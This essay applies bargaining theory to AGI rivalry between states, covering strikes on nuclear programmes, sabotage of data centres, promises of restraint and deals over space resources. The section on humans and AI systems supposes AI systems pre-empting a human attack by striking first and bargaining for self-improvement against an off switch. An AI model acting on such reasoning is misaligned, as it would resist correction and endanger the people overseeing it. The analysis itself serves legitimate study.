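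In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically compared the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, with cases in which a state left a rival's programme alone. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, if they had fought the other country before, if their foreign policy interests were far apart, or if the other government was highly autocratic. In the bargaining model, all three factors affect how badly the declining side expects its rival to treat it after the shift in power.

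The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests conflict in many places today. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so their findings are weak evidence of how one nuclear power would respond to another's AI programme.

Several of the recorded attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. Such attacks are rare in peacetime. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. On 13 June 2025, it began a much larger campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. The United States bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so the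 attackers were responding to what Iran might be able to do later.

An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The strikes therefore also left the attackers knowing less about the programme, and in Debs and Monteiro's model poor information makes another attack more likely. By March 2026, the United States and Iran were fighting again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

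In nearly all these cases, the attacker was much stronger than its target. A country that had fallen behind in AGI would have to attack a stronger one. The best-known precedent is Japan in 1941. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's size at the end of that year to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944, as an American embargo had also cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan attacked even though many of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war. A weaker side may accept poor odds if it expects worse ones later, but Japan did not face a nuclear power.

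Other wars came shortly before or after a sudden jump in a rival's strength. Goldstein takes several examples from the political scientist Jack Levy. Japan attacked Russia in 1904, when Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, the year after Egypt agreed to buy a large quantity of Czech arms. In each case, the attacker could identify a particular project or purchase and estimate when it would strengthen the rival.

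Economic growth is usually harder to pin to a date. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, notes that balance-of-power logic may call for preventive war even against a state growing too large by natural processes. But a government that wants to stop such growth has no obvious target or deadline. A self-copying factory in space would provide both, but an economy that merely grew faster every year might not.

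Nobody has a reliable figure for how often large, foreseen shifts in power lead to war. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counted 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, and the declining side did not necessarily start those wars out of fear of the future. The record of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons after the United States suggests a much lower rate. Some very large shifts were also peaceful even though neither side had nuclear weapons. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it in the decades before 1914.

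A better test would compare all pairs of states, including those that stayed at peace, and would measure the shifts that governments expected, since a preventive attacker acts before the shift happens. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson attempted this in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They estimated how the balance of military capabilities between states was likely to change and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. This supports the bargaining theory, but it doesn't mean that a large expected shift usually leads to war. If two rivals have a 0.1% chance of war in a normal year, a shift that triples the risk still leaves a 99.7% chance of peace. Forecasts based on past data also don't show what leaders believed at the time, and beliefs are likely to matter even more with AGI because it has no track record.

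### The argument over AGI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the most prominent claim that states would act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state bids for dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

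Their argument depends on their view that an attack would cost much less than a war. A lower cost can reverse the earlier conclusion about limited strikes. In the earlier example, a strike that cost 2 had to delay the shift by at least five periods to be worthwhile. A cyberattack that cost 0.3 would be worthwhile even if it delayed the shift by only one period, because an extra period before the shift is worth about 0.5. The declining side could repeat the attack for as long as it kept working.

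There is some precedent for this. Around 2009, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran soon replaced them, and it had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten the attackers.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued against critics that a superpower would not stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into a form of deterrence. This is close to the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the threat of attack works so well that nobody has to carry it out. This outcome requires each side to see what the other is doing and to know what would provoke an attack.

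*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that either requirement would hold. It argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection concerns how much of the shift an attack would prevent. Even an attack that took few resources and carried little risk would be a waste if it stopped nothing, and the researcher would presumably expect a country to recover quickly from a cyberattack on a few data centres.

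In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on the size of the shift in power. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman point out that China and Russia would then understand it too, so they would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk war to stop it. In the notation used earlier, *p*<sub>2</sub>, the rising side's later chance of winning, is close to 1 in this argument.

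Katzke and Futerman adopt that assumption to show what follows from it, without arguing that it is true. They accept that if superintelligence increased military strength only gradually, rivals could build their own and keep up. Their conclusion is therefore a strong objection to anyone who cites the prospect of a decisive advantage as a reason to race, but a much weaker one to someone who doubts that superintelligence would give such an advantage.

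They also allow for exceptions. A rival might not realise how important the project was, or the leader might keep it secret. They think the first contradicts the usual argument for racing and the second is unlikely, given how large the project would have to be. A third exception is a race so close that the rival believes it can win. Suppose the weaker side could expect 30 from a war over a prize of 100, as in the opening example. If it gave itself a 40% chance of winning a winner-take-all race, continuing to race would be worth 40, so it would not attack. If it came to think its chance was below 30%, it would do better to fight. A close race might therefore stay peaceful until one side concluded that it was losing.

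An all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the weaker side as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think it might instead try a limited attack with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to contain the conflict. They add that the option of a non-nuclear attack could make war more likely, because such an attack seems less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

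In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge war unlikely. They analysed three scenarios using a framework of four variables, each of which corresponds to part of the bargaining model. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes this framework from a later version of the paper.

| Variable | Counterpart in the bargaining model |
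|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | The change from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> |
| How effective preventive measures would be | How much of the shift an attack would prevent, and for how long |
| What those measures would cost | The declining side's cost of war |
| Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable | How much the declining side expects to keep after the shift |

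The estimate is low because an attack makes sense only if several of these factors favor it at once. Leaders would have to believe that AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, leaving them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without leading to a general war.

The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the paper's most surprising finding, that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker would then be the country that was ahead, as the United States was in 1945. It would still be a declining side, because its lead would shrink once a rival also had AGI. AGI might also make its attack easier and more effective, and its leaders would already have seen what the technology could do.

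In 2026, a former White House official urged the American government to prepare for espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes on data centres in case China came close to reaching AGI first. The weaker side may therefore have more reason to fear being attacked than to start a war itself.

Whether the weaker side would attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. Clark notes that telling governments how powerful AGI could be might make an attack more likely, but that withholding this from them seems indefensible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) also links beliefs about AGI to aggression. In an exercise with American participants, those who thought AGI would favour the first mover wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants in an exercise do not bear the consequences of what they recommend, so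 this is only weak evidence of what a real government would do.

Chinese leaders' beliefs may differ from American ones. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI development closely and doubts that American security could stop it from doing so. But it notes that more of China's influential figures seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stayed sceptical and were wrong, China might recognise the shift in power only when it was too late to prevent it. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would leave China with less time to negotiate.

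*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives similar reasons for doubt. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, so their estimate of *p*<sub>2</sub> may hardly change. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres might be more effective, but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, which could make a war between them far more destructive.

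The paper also explains how those doubts could prove wrong. The Cuban missile crisis shows that a government will sometimes risk nuclear war to avoid a strategic disadvantage, and the paper argues that this would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The paper also points to Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war, even if the crisis began for other reasons. China could also disrupt American AI by blockading Taiwan, which might seem less dangerous than bombing data centres in the United States.

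Disbelief will probably fade before the other restraints. The same paper quotes President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins. A leader can say this without expecting superintelligence, but one who already sees AI as a race with a single winner may not need much persuading to expect it. The obstacles to a successful attack should last longer, especially the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would remain until AI could defeat it, if it ever can.

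The historical record therefore gives more reason to think that open war between nuclear powers is unlikely than to think that sabotage is unlikely. States have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker rivals, and have acted covertly when bombing seemed too dangerous. They have also repeatedly let rivals acquire nuclear weapons. But no government has had to decide whether to accept a permanent loss of power to a rival whose economy was doubling every few months, so past restraint gives only limited reassurance.

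### Humans and AI systems as the two parties

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humanity and AI systems, with humanity as the declining side. He expects the power of AI systems to grow because AI improves predictably with more data and computing power. Some abilities have also appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems could eventually speed up their own improvement. Humans would therefore face the same commitment problem as a declining state.

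Goldstein adds that the rising side might foresee a preventive attack and pre-empt it by striking first. Without fear of such an attack, AI systems that expected to grow stronger would do better to wait.

The two sides might also be bargaining over the sources of power. AI systems might want the right to improve themselves, while humans might want a switch that could turn the systems off. Either concession would weaken the side that made it, as ceding islands would have weakened Finland in 1939. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power to some extent. Fearon's model of territory gives a little more hope, because in it small concessions keep the peace by shifting power only slightly each time. But for the same approach to work here, self-improvement would have to come in small steps that both sides could measure, and sudden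 jumps in ability would make that impossible.

Difficulty with measurement also causes the other main problem Goldstein describes, which is disagreement about who would win. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and a score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a probability of victory. The two sides might also interpret the same evidence differently. Humans who think AI is a tool that can never act for itself may be certain they would win. As with the secret weapon in the opening example, no division would then satisfy both sides unless the AI systems rated their own chances very low.

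If a war did break out, the two sides might find it unusually hard to limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, each side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

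Human enemies often reach that level of confidence without talking to each other. Rivers, borders and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons give them obvious places to stop, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. Many of these work because both sides have something similar to lose. One country may spare another's cities in the hope that its own will be spared. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

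Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. Better tests of AI abilities would reduce disagreement about who would win. Humans could give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides had a border to respect. They could also publish a list matching each human city to a computing cluster, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. Trade would give both sides more to lose from war.

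Goldstein suggests dealing with shifting power directly by limiting how fast AI may improve and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. But human states would have to enforce these restrictions while competing with one another. Any state that slowed down to reduce the danger from AI would have to trust its rivals not to use the time to overtake it.

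## Promises of restraint by the side that is pulling ahead

A leader that fears a preventive attack could slow down, but it would probably rather keep its lead and convince its rival that it is not a threat. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could do that. They use "trampling" to mean threatening another country's survival with an AI-based advantage, and "restraint" to mean a decision not to trample anyone even if American AI would make it easy. They think restraint would serve American interests by making war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable, even though this somewhat reduced its chances of winning a nuclear war.

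The rival has to judge how the United States would behave once it was far stronger. A penalty for breaking a promise may matter today but be trivial later, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. In the growth example, the leader's output rises from 60 to 600 in 15 years, so a fine equal to a year's output at the start would equal only about five weeks' output at the end. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how the United States would behave later, because other countries can still constrain it now.

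The leading side's intentions can change after it promises restraint, which is called the type shift problem. An election can replace a cautious government with an aggressive one, and cautious leaders may change their minds once domination becomes easy. No leader has ever held that much power, so a rival has no track record to go on and may assume the worst.

### Costs that could back a promise

Private assurances require no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would give them as readily as a restrained one. Regular talks are still somewhat useful because they provide the rival with new evidence as governments change, and the leading side may learn from them that its rival is losing confidence.

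Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands, so that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, or sink costs by spending something now that it cannot get back. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs, which a government will incur later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can recover by keeping its word.

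Patell and Guest adapt these ideas to promises of restraint in a simple game. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader becomes dominant and chooses whether to trample it. Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war and that the rival would lose 50 if trampled. An aggressive leader would gain 100 from trampling, while a restrained leader would gain nothing from it. The rival cannot tell which kind of leader it faces. The table gives the usual examples for threats of war, and its last column applies the game to promises of restraint.

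| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Usual example | Cost that would restrain an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon | At least 100 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No amount |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad | No amount |
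| Reducible cost | Now, with some or all of it recoverable | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | At least 100 |

The United States could try to bind itself by publicly promising to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from violating that sovereignty, and the penalty for breaking the promise is 30. The leader would make the promise, wait until the United States was dominant, then break it and still gain 70. To deter such a leader, the penalty has to be at least as large as the whole gain from the violation.

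Concern for its reputation is unlikely to stop a government from breaking such a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. Foreign governments could withhold trade and cooperation, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers this only a slight check even today, and a dominant country might no longer need either. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since a leader might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that it would matter enough to keep the promise credible.

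Sunk costs can make a threat believable because a government that is ready to fight will usually pay more to show it than one that is bluffing. They don't work for promises of restraint, because an aggressive government will pay more than a restrained one to be believed. If a war would cost either government 10, the restrained one would pay up to 10 to avoid it. The aggressive one would pay up to 110, because avoiding the war would also let it gain 100 later. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. The United States could spend heavily for years on research into making AI obey rules of restraint, but an aggressive government would be willing to pay for that research too.

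A reducible cost works like a deposit. The leader hands over assets worth 100 and gets them back only if it keeps its promise. The threshold is the same as for tying hands, but the punishment doesn't depend on angry voters or on foreign governments that have lost their leverage. Quek also found some evidence that people take such signals seriously. In experiments, 1,707 American adults rated how likely a country was to carry out a threat, on a scale from 0 to 6. Raising a reducible cost from nothing to a low level raised the average rating from 3.1 to 4.0, while a low cost of any other kind made no significant difference. But the participants were judging a threat between two imaginary countries, which is very different from a government judging a promise on which its survival depends.

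In the game, a penalty of 100 makes both kinds of leader keep the promise, so the rival is safe but never learns which kind it faces. The promise would reveal the leader's intentions only if an aggressive leader refused to make it, even though refusing would bring war. Patell and Guest show that this requires a penalty of at least 110. Keeping the promise must also lower an aggressive leader's payoff by at least 10, perhaps because the leader fears that its rival will catch up. The rival would then learn which kind of leader it faces, but it would end up at war with every leader that refused.

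A restrained government might later turn aggressive. The rival should stay at peace only if the chance of this is no more than what it would lose from war divided by what it would lose from being trampled. Here that limit is 10/50, or 20%. If the chance is 5% each year, the cumulative chance passes 20% in the fifth year. The limit matters only if the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government. A penalty of 100 would also restrain a government that turned aggressive later, unless it valued dominance at more than 100.

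Governments may be unwilling to accept penalties this large. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. Reiter's evidence concerns threats to fight. A promise of restraint cannot draw a government into a war, but it could stop the government from fighting a war it later thought necessary, so governments would probably be reluctant to make that commitment too.

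### Taking away the option to attack

If the leader were unable to trample anyone, its rival would not have to worry about the leader's intentions. Patell and Guest call a measure that achieves this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader could provide such a guarantee by building AI that either lacks the dangerous abilities or refuses to use them even when its operator orders it to.

American developers could write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer intends an AI system to behave. The United States has already made this commitment in the United Nations Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. A rival could read the published specification but could not easily check whether the model running in a military data centre followed it. Training does not reliably make models obey their specifications, and anyone who has a model's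 weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Even a model that always obeyed a rule against designing weapons might not be enough. It could still help invent a sensor that the armed forces later used to find submarines. It would also have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same rule. But a method that locked in a rule for many generations of AI would make mistakes harder to correct, and a malicious government could use it to lock in its own rule.

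Rules built into the chips would be harder to remove. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips fitted with devices that could prove how the chips were used or block uses that broke an agreed rule. A rival could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size without seeing the model. But it would learn nothing about chips that lacked the device. A government could also report some of its chips as missing and move them to a secret data centre. Devices that enforced the rule would still block the secret work, but devices that only recorded what the chips did would not. The armed forces might replace the restricted chip in a drone or missile with an ordinary one when war began. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several more years to develop.

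American institutions could also make an attack harder to order. The president can use force without prior approval from Congress, but must normally report it within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees. Administrations have read these limits narrowly. Government lawyers argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" and that those on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Congress could also end the waivers that let only a handful of its members know about some secret weapons programmes. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint.

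A rival could study the new laws and appointments, but it could not see whether secret programmes complied. The wording could also leave gaps. One earlier bill required consultation only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week. A first strike by AI-run weapons might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner. A later Congress could also repeal any of these laws, so they make an attack politically harder but don't rule it out.

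### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept their more speculative proposals today, because it would have to give up so much control.

The side that is pulling ahead could make its promise of restraint more credible through escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit from the leader. Reiter notes that ancient Greek city-states similarly exchanged hostages when oaths alone were not enough to secure a peace. The United States could, for example, place many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. The rival could check that the chips were there, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

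The deposit might still be too small, since chips that are valuable today could be worth little to a much larger economy. The United States could add to it as its economy grew, but the amount needed might be more than any government would hand over. If the agreement set a date for returning the deposit, an aggressive leader could wait to attack until after that date. It could also try to take the chips back by force. A host ready to destroy them at the first sign of aggression would make this harder, because the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

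Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can be used only for defence. A shield might fire only after detecting an attack, or a missile might disable itself on entering the rival's airspace. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, although these restrain individual officers, not the state. The rival would have to inspect the shields and make sure nobody could remove their limits. It would also need to know that the leader had few unrestricted weapons and was not building more. If a shield had to recognise an attack, the leader might fake one to unlock it, or the rival might hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that only has to detect its own location would be harder to fool.

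Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by disabling something the attacker values. For example, a switch could cut the power to the leader's military data centres when sensors detected that the leader had struck first. The rival would have to confirm that the switch worked and that the leader was not building new data centres that the switch couldn't reach. The leader would worry that the rival could set off the switch with forged evidence and disarm the leader without fighting, and a heavier penalty would make the leader more reluctant to trust the sensors.

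The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a milder automatic penalty. If any party reported that another had seriously failed to comply, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty may depend on other states to carry it out.

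The leader could also give its rival leverage by leaving its own AI industry open to attack. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the Perry World House volume, points out that this reassures the rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter the leader from behaving badly. America's AI industry is large and has many duplicate facilities, most of them privately owned, so it would be hard to make vulnerable enough. Doing so would also mean giving up defences that might deter a preventive attack.

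### When a promise might be enough

None of these measures is likely to reassure a rival that is sure the United States will become dominant and will want to trample it. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to make credible to such a rival, though several measures together might succeed with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They think reassurance is much easier if the rival has doubts, which they consider the more realistic case.

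In the game, with the numbers above, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%. Suppose it puts each of the three chances discussed earlier at 70%: that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, and that it would then trample its rival. Multiplied together, these give about a 34% chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If promises and safeguards lowered only the last estimate to 40%, the overall chance would fall to just under 20% and the rival would hold back. But if the rival were certain that the United States would become dominant, the same safeguards would leave the risk at 40%, and the rival would still attack.

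A promise of restraint may not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs protection only until then. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which expects power to shift gradually, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. It acknowledges that such promises would not remove every fear, but describes them as a base for further measures.

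Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that the United States expects to have some. If the safeguards in the example also raised the rival's first two estimates from 70% to 80%, the total would be about 26% and the rival would attack after all.

The United States currently shows little sign of restraint. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* quotes the US National Security Strategy's statement that AI "will decide the future of military power". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying that the United States is leading China and everyone else in AI and will continue to do so. Mueller expects foreign governments to trust actions over words when the two conflict. Racing hard would make it more difficult to reassure a rival, but slowing down might not change the rival's view quickly, because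 reputations take time to change.

### Safety without a share

Even a perfectly credible promise of restraint would protect only the rival's survival, as a nuclear deterrent does. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between a sovereignty guarantee, which assures other states that one country's AI will not threaten their security, and a balance of power guarantee, which limits how far that country can get ahead. Patell and Guest's proposals are sovereignty guarantees, which the leader could keep while still taking the whole solar system.

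A promise not to attack may be enough for a government that mainly wants to survive, but a great power may want more. IAPS counts China as almost completely disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or if China ceases to be a great power. A promise not to attack China would help the Party stay in power, but it wouldn't help China remain a great power.

The same is true in Fearon's model, where the declining side fears having to accept bad terms, not being invaded. If the resources in the original example are in space, the declining side still needs a third of them to stay at peace, and a promise to leave its territory alone doesn't guarantee it that share.

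Such a promise would still make war less likely if the rival resisted mainly because it feared conquest. In the nuclear example, a fully believed promise of safety would reduce the rival's stake in the asteroids from 55 to 10, so the rival would accept no more than a 10% risk of war. It would be safer but have less leverage to demand a share. The leader's shields might weaken the rival's position further, because weapons that can fire only in self-defence can still guard solar collectors. A scheme that protected the rival's territory could therefore help make an unequal division of space irreversible.

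A promise to share is harder to design than a promise not to strike first. A first strike is a single event that sensors might detect and that could trigger a penalty, but the leader could deny its rival a share simply by continuing to build. Patell and Guest also worry that if the United States could bind itself, its adversaries might pressure it into unreasonable commitments. They consider respect for sovereignty a reasonable demand, but the two sides would probably disagree about whether a demand for a third of the asteroids was reasonable.

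If the leader limited its computing power or gave the rival access to its best models, the rival would have a better chance of reaching space. Aarne and Petrie recognise that these measures are demanding, because the leader would have to give up a large technological advantage and the two sides would have to agree on what balance to preserve. Neither measure would guarantee the rival any particular share of space resources.

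A penalty for breaking a promise to share would deter the leader only if it were at least as large as what the leader could gain by keeping the rival's share. If that share were a third of the Sun's output, it would be more than 700 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and no deposit the leader could leave on Earth is likely to be worth as much.

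## Dividing space resources before the leader is known

A country that doesn't yet know whether it will lead has reason to guarantee both sides a share of space resources, because it could otherwise be the one left with almost nothing. Once it knows it is ahead, it has little reason to promise its rival a third of the Sun's output. Forethought makes this argument in its 2026 essay on post-AGI agreements, using the United States and China as its example. An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 3*, suggested that the leading nations could split the gains from AGI instead of racing for them, and could make similar agreements about colonising space.

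The deal would work like insurance. A homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before the lightning strikes.

### What certainty is worth

In Forethought's example, each side now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each has an even chance of winning. Both have logarithmic utility, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good for them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

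If utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, 1 unit has a utility of 0, 100 units have a utility of 2, and 10,000 have a utility of 4. The gamble, an even chance of 10,000 units or 1, therefore has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Either side would accept as little as 100 units, or 1% of the total, rather than gamble. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times that minimum.

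This gain comes entirely from removing risk, because the example leaves out the losses from war. It is therefore additional to the gain from avoiding those losses, which the bargaining models describe.

### How the window closes

A side with a chance *p* of winning expects a utility of 4*p* from the gamble, the same as from a guaranteed 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units. An even split gives it a utility of log<sub>10</sub> 5,000, or about 3.70, so it prefers the split only if *p* is below about 92%. The same limit applies to its rival, whose chance is 1 − *p*, so both prefer an even split only if *p* is between about 8% and 92%.

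Outside that range the two sides can still reach a deal, but only a lopsided one. The table shows the minimum each side would accept and the surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after both minimums are met.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's minimum | Weaker side's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
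| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

If both sides are using their information well, their estimates already account for any predictable change in the odds, so the weaker side can't expect its chances to improve by waiting. For example, a chance of 80% today might become 65% or 95% next year with equal probability. The surplus would then be 9,577 or 3,689, which averages 6,633, compared with 8,409 today. Forethought proves that in this model the expected surplus never rises with time, whatever the starting odds.

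The stronger side may still want to wait. Suppose the two sides would divide the surplus equally whenever they made a deal. The stronger side would get 5,789 units today. If it waited a year, it would get either 5,187 or 8,154, a gamble worth about 6,500 to it. The weaker side would get 4,211 today, while waiting is worth only about 2,980 to it. The weaker side could offer the stronger one 6,600 units now and keep 3,400, and both would do better than by waiting. In this example, they would lose only about 500 units between them by waiting a year, because they could still make a deal then, but they would lose much more by waiting until one side had won.

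The window for agreeing on a division depends on how uncertain the outcome is, not on how similar the two economies are in size. In the growth example that began with outputs of 60 and 40, anyone who trusted the equation would have known from the start who would win, so the leader would have had no risk of losing to insure against. Better forecasts could therefore close the window while the two sides were still nearly equal.

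### Sides that don't mind gambling

In the example, the benefit of sharing the risk comes mostly from the assumption of logarithmic utility. A side that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, half a unit more than an even split would give it. It would therefore gain nothing from sharing the risk.

Two such sides could still gain by avoiding conflict. If competing for dominance would destroy a tenth of the winner's resources, the gamble would be worth about 4,500 units to each side. Both would then prefer any split that gave each of them between 4,500 and 5,500 units, which is the ordinary bargaining range.

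Governments probably fall between these cases. A government that mainly wants security and comfort for its people on Earth would have little use for a second star, while one that wants to spread its way of life across as many worlds as possible might value the thousandth star as much as the first. Forethought notes that people with impartial moral aims may also value resources more linearly than people who want them for themselves.

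If only one side values resources linearly, a deal is still possible, but that side gets better terms. At even odds, it would insist on at least slightly more than 5,000 units, while its rival would accept as few as 100. If they split the surplus equally, the linear side would get about 7,450 units and its rival about 2,550. Each side would therefore gain by pretending not to mind gambling, which is another case of private information and an incentive to misrepresent it.

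### Optimists and modest defeats

Forethought also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. With logarithmic utility, they can disagree a great deal and still accept an even split. If each were 90% sure of winning, each would still demand only 3,981 units. If each were 95% sure, each would demand 6,310, and no fixed division could satisfy both. With linear utility, they can disagree only slightly. If each put its own chance at 55%, each would demand about 5,500 units, and only the costs of conflict could make a deal possible.

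A deal whose terms depended on the outcome could help the optimists. Suppose the winner agreed to keep 9,000 units and give the loser 1,000. A side that was 95% sure of winning would value this deal at about 8,060 units and the gamble at only 6,310, because the deal would take little from it if it won and give it a lot if it lost. Both sides could accept the deal even if each was almost certain of winning.

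The most important assumption may be that one side will dominate if there is no deal. If the winner would instead get 6,000 units and the loser 4,000, a gamble at even odds would be worth about as much as a guaranteed 4,900 units, so an even split would add only 2%. A government that expects followers to catch up, as they did in about a fifth of Sytsma's simulations, therefore gains little from agreeing to an even split in advance.

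Governments may also come to believe that one country could dominate too late to reach a deal before the leader is known. Seeing one country's AI improve itself would be most likely to convince them, but it would also reveal the likely winner. An early deal therefore requires both governments to take dominance seriously while it is still hypothetical.

### Deciding before anyone has reflected

The main objection to early deals is that people would settle the far future before they understood it. Forethought likens this concern to the reason for rules that stop children from taking on debt or signing long-term employment contracts. Forethought also cites Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became very rich. A poor country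 could sell its claim to space resources just as cheaply.

One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum summary of the essay, replied that if the United States and China could cooperate this well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. That would give people time to reflect and could leave more time to make a deal. On Forethought's numbers, each side would rather race than stay at 10 units forever, because the gamble is worth 100. But those numbers leave out the danger from superintelligence itself, which is why the reader wants to wait.

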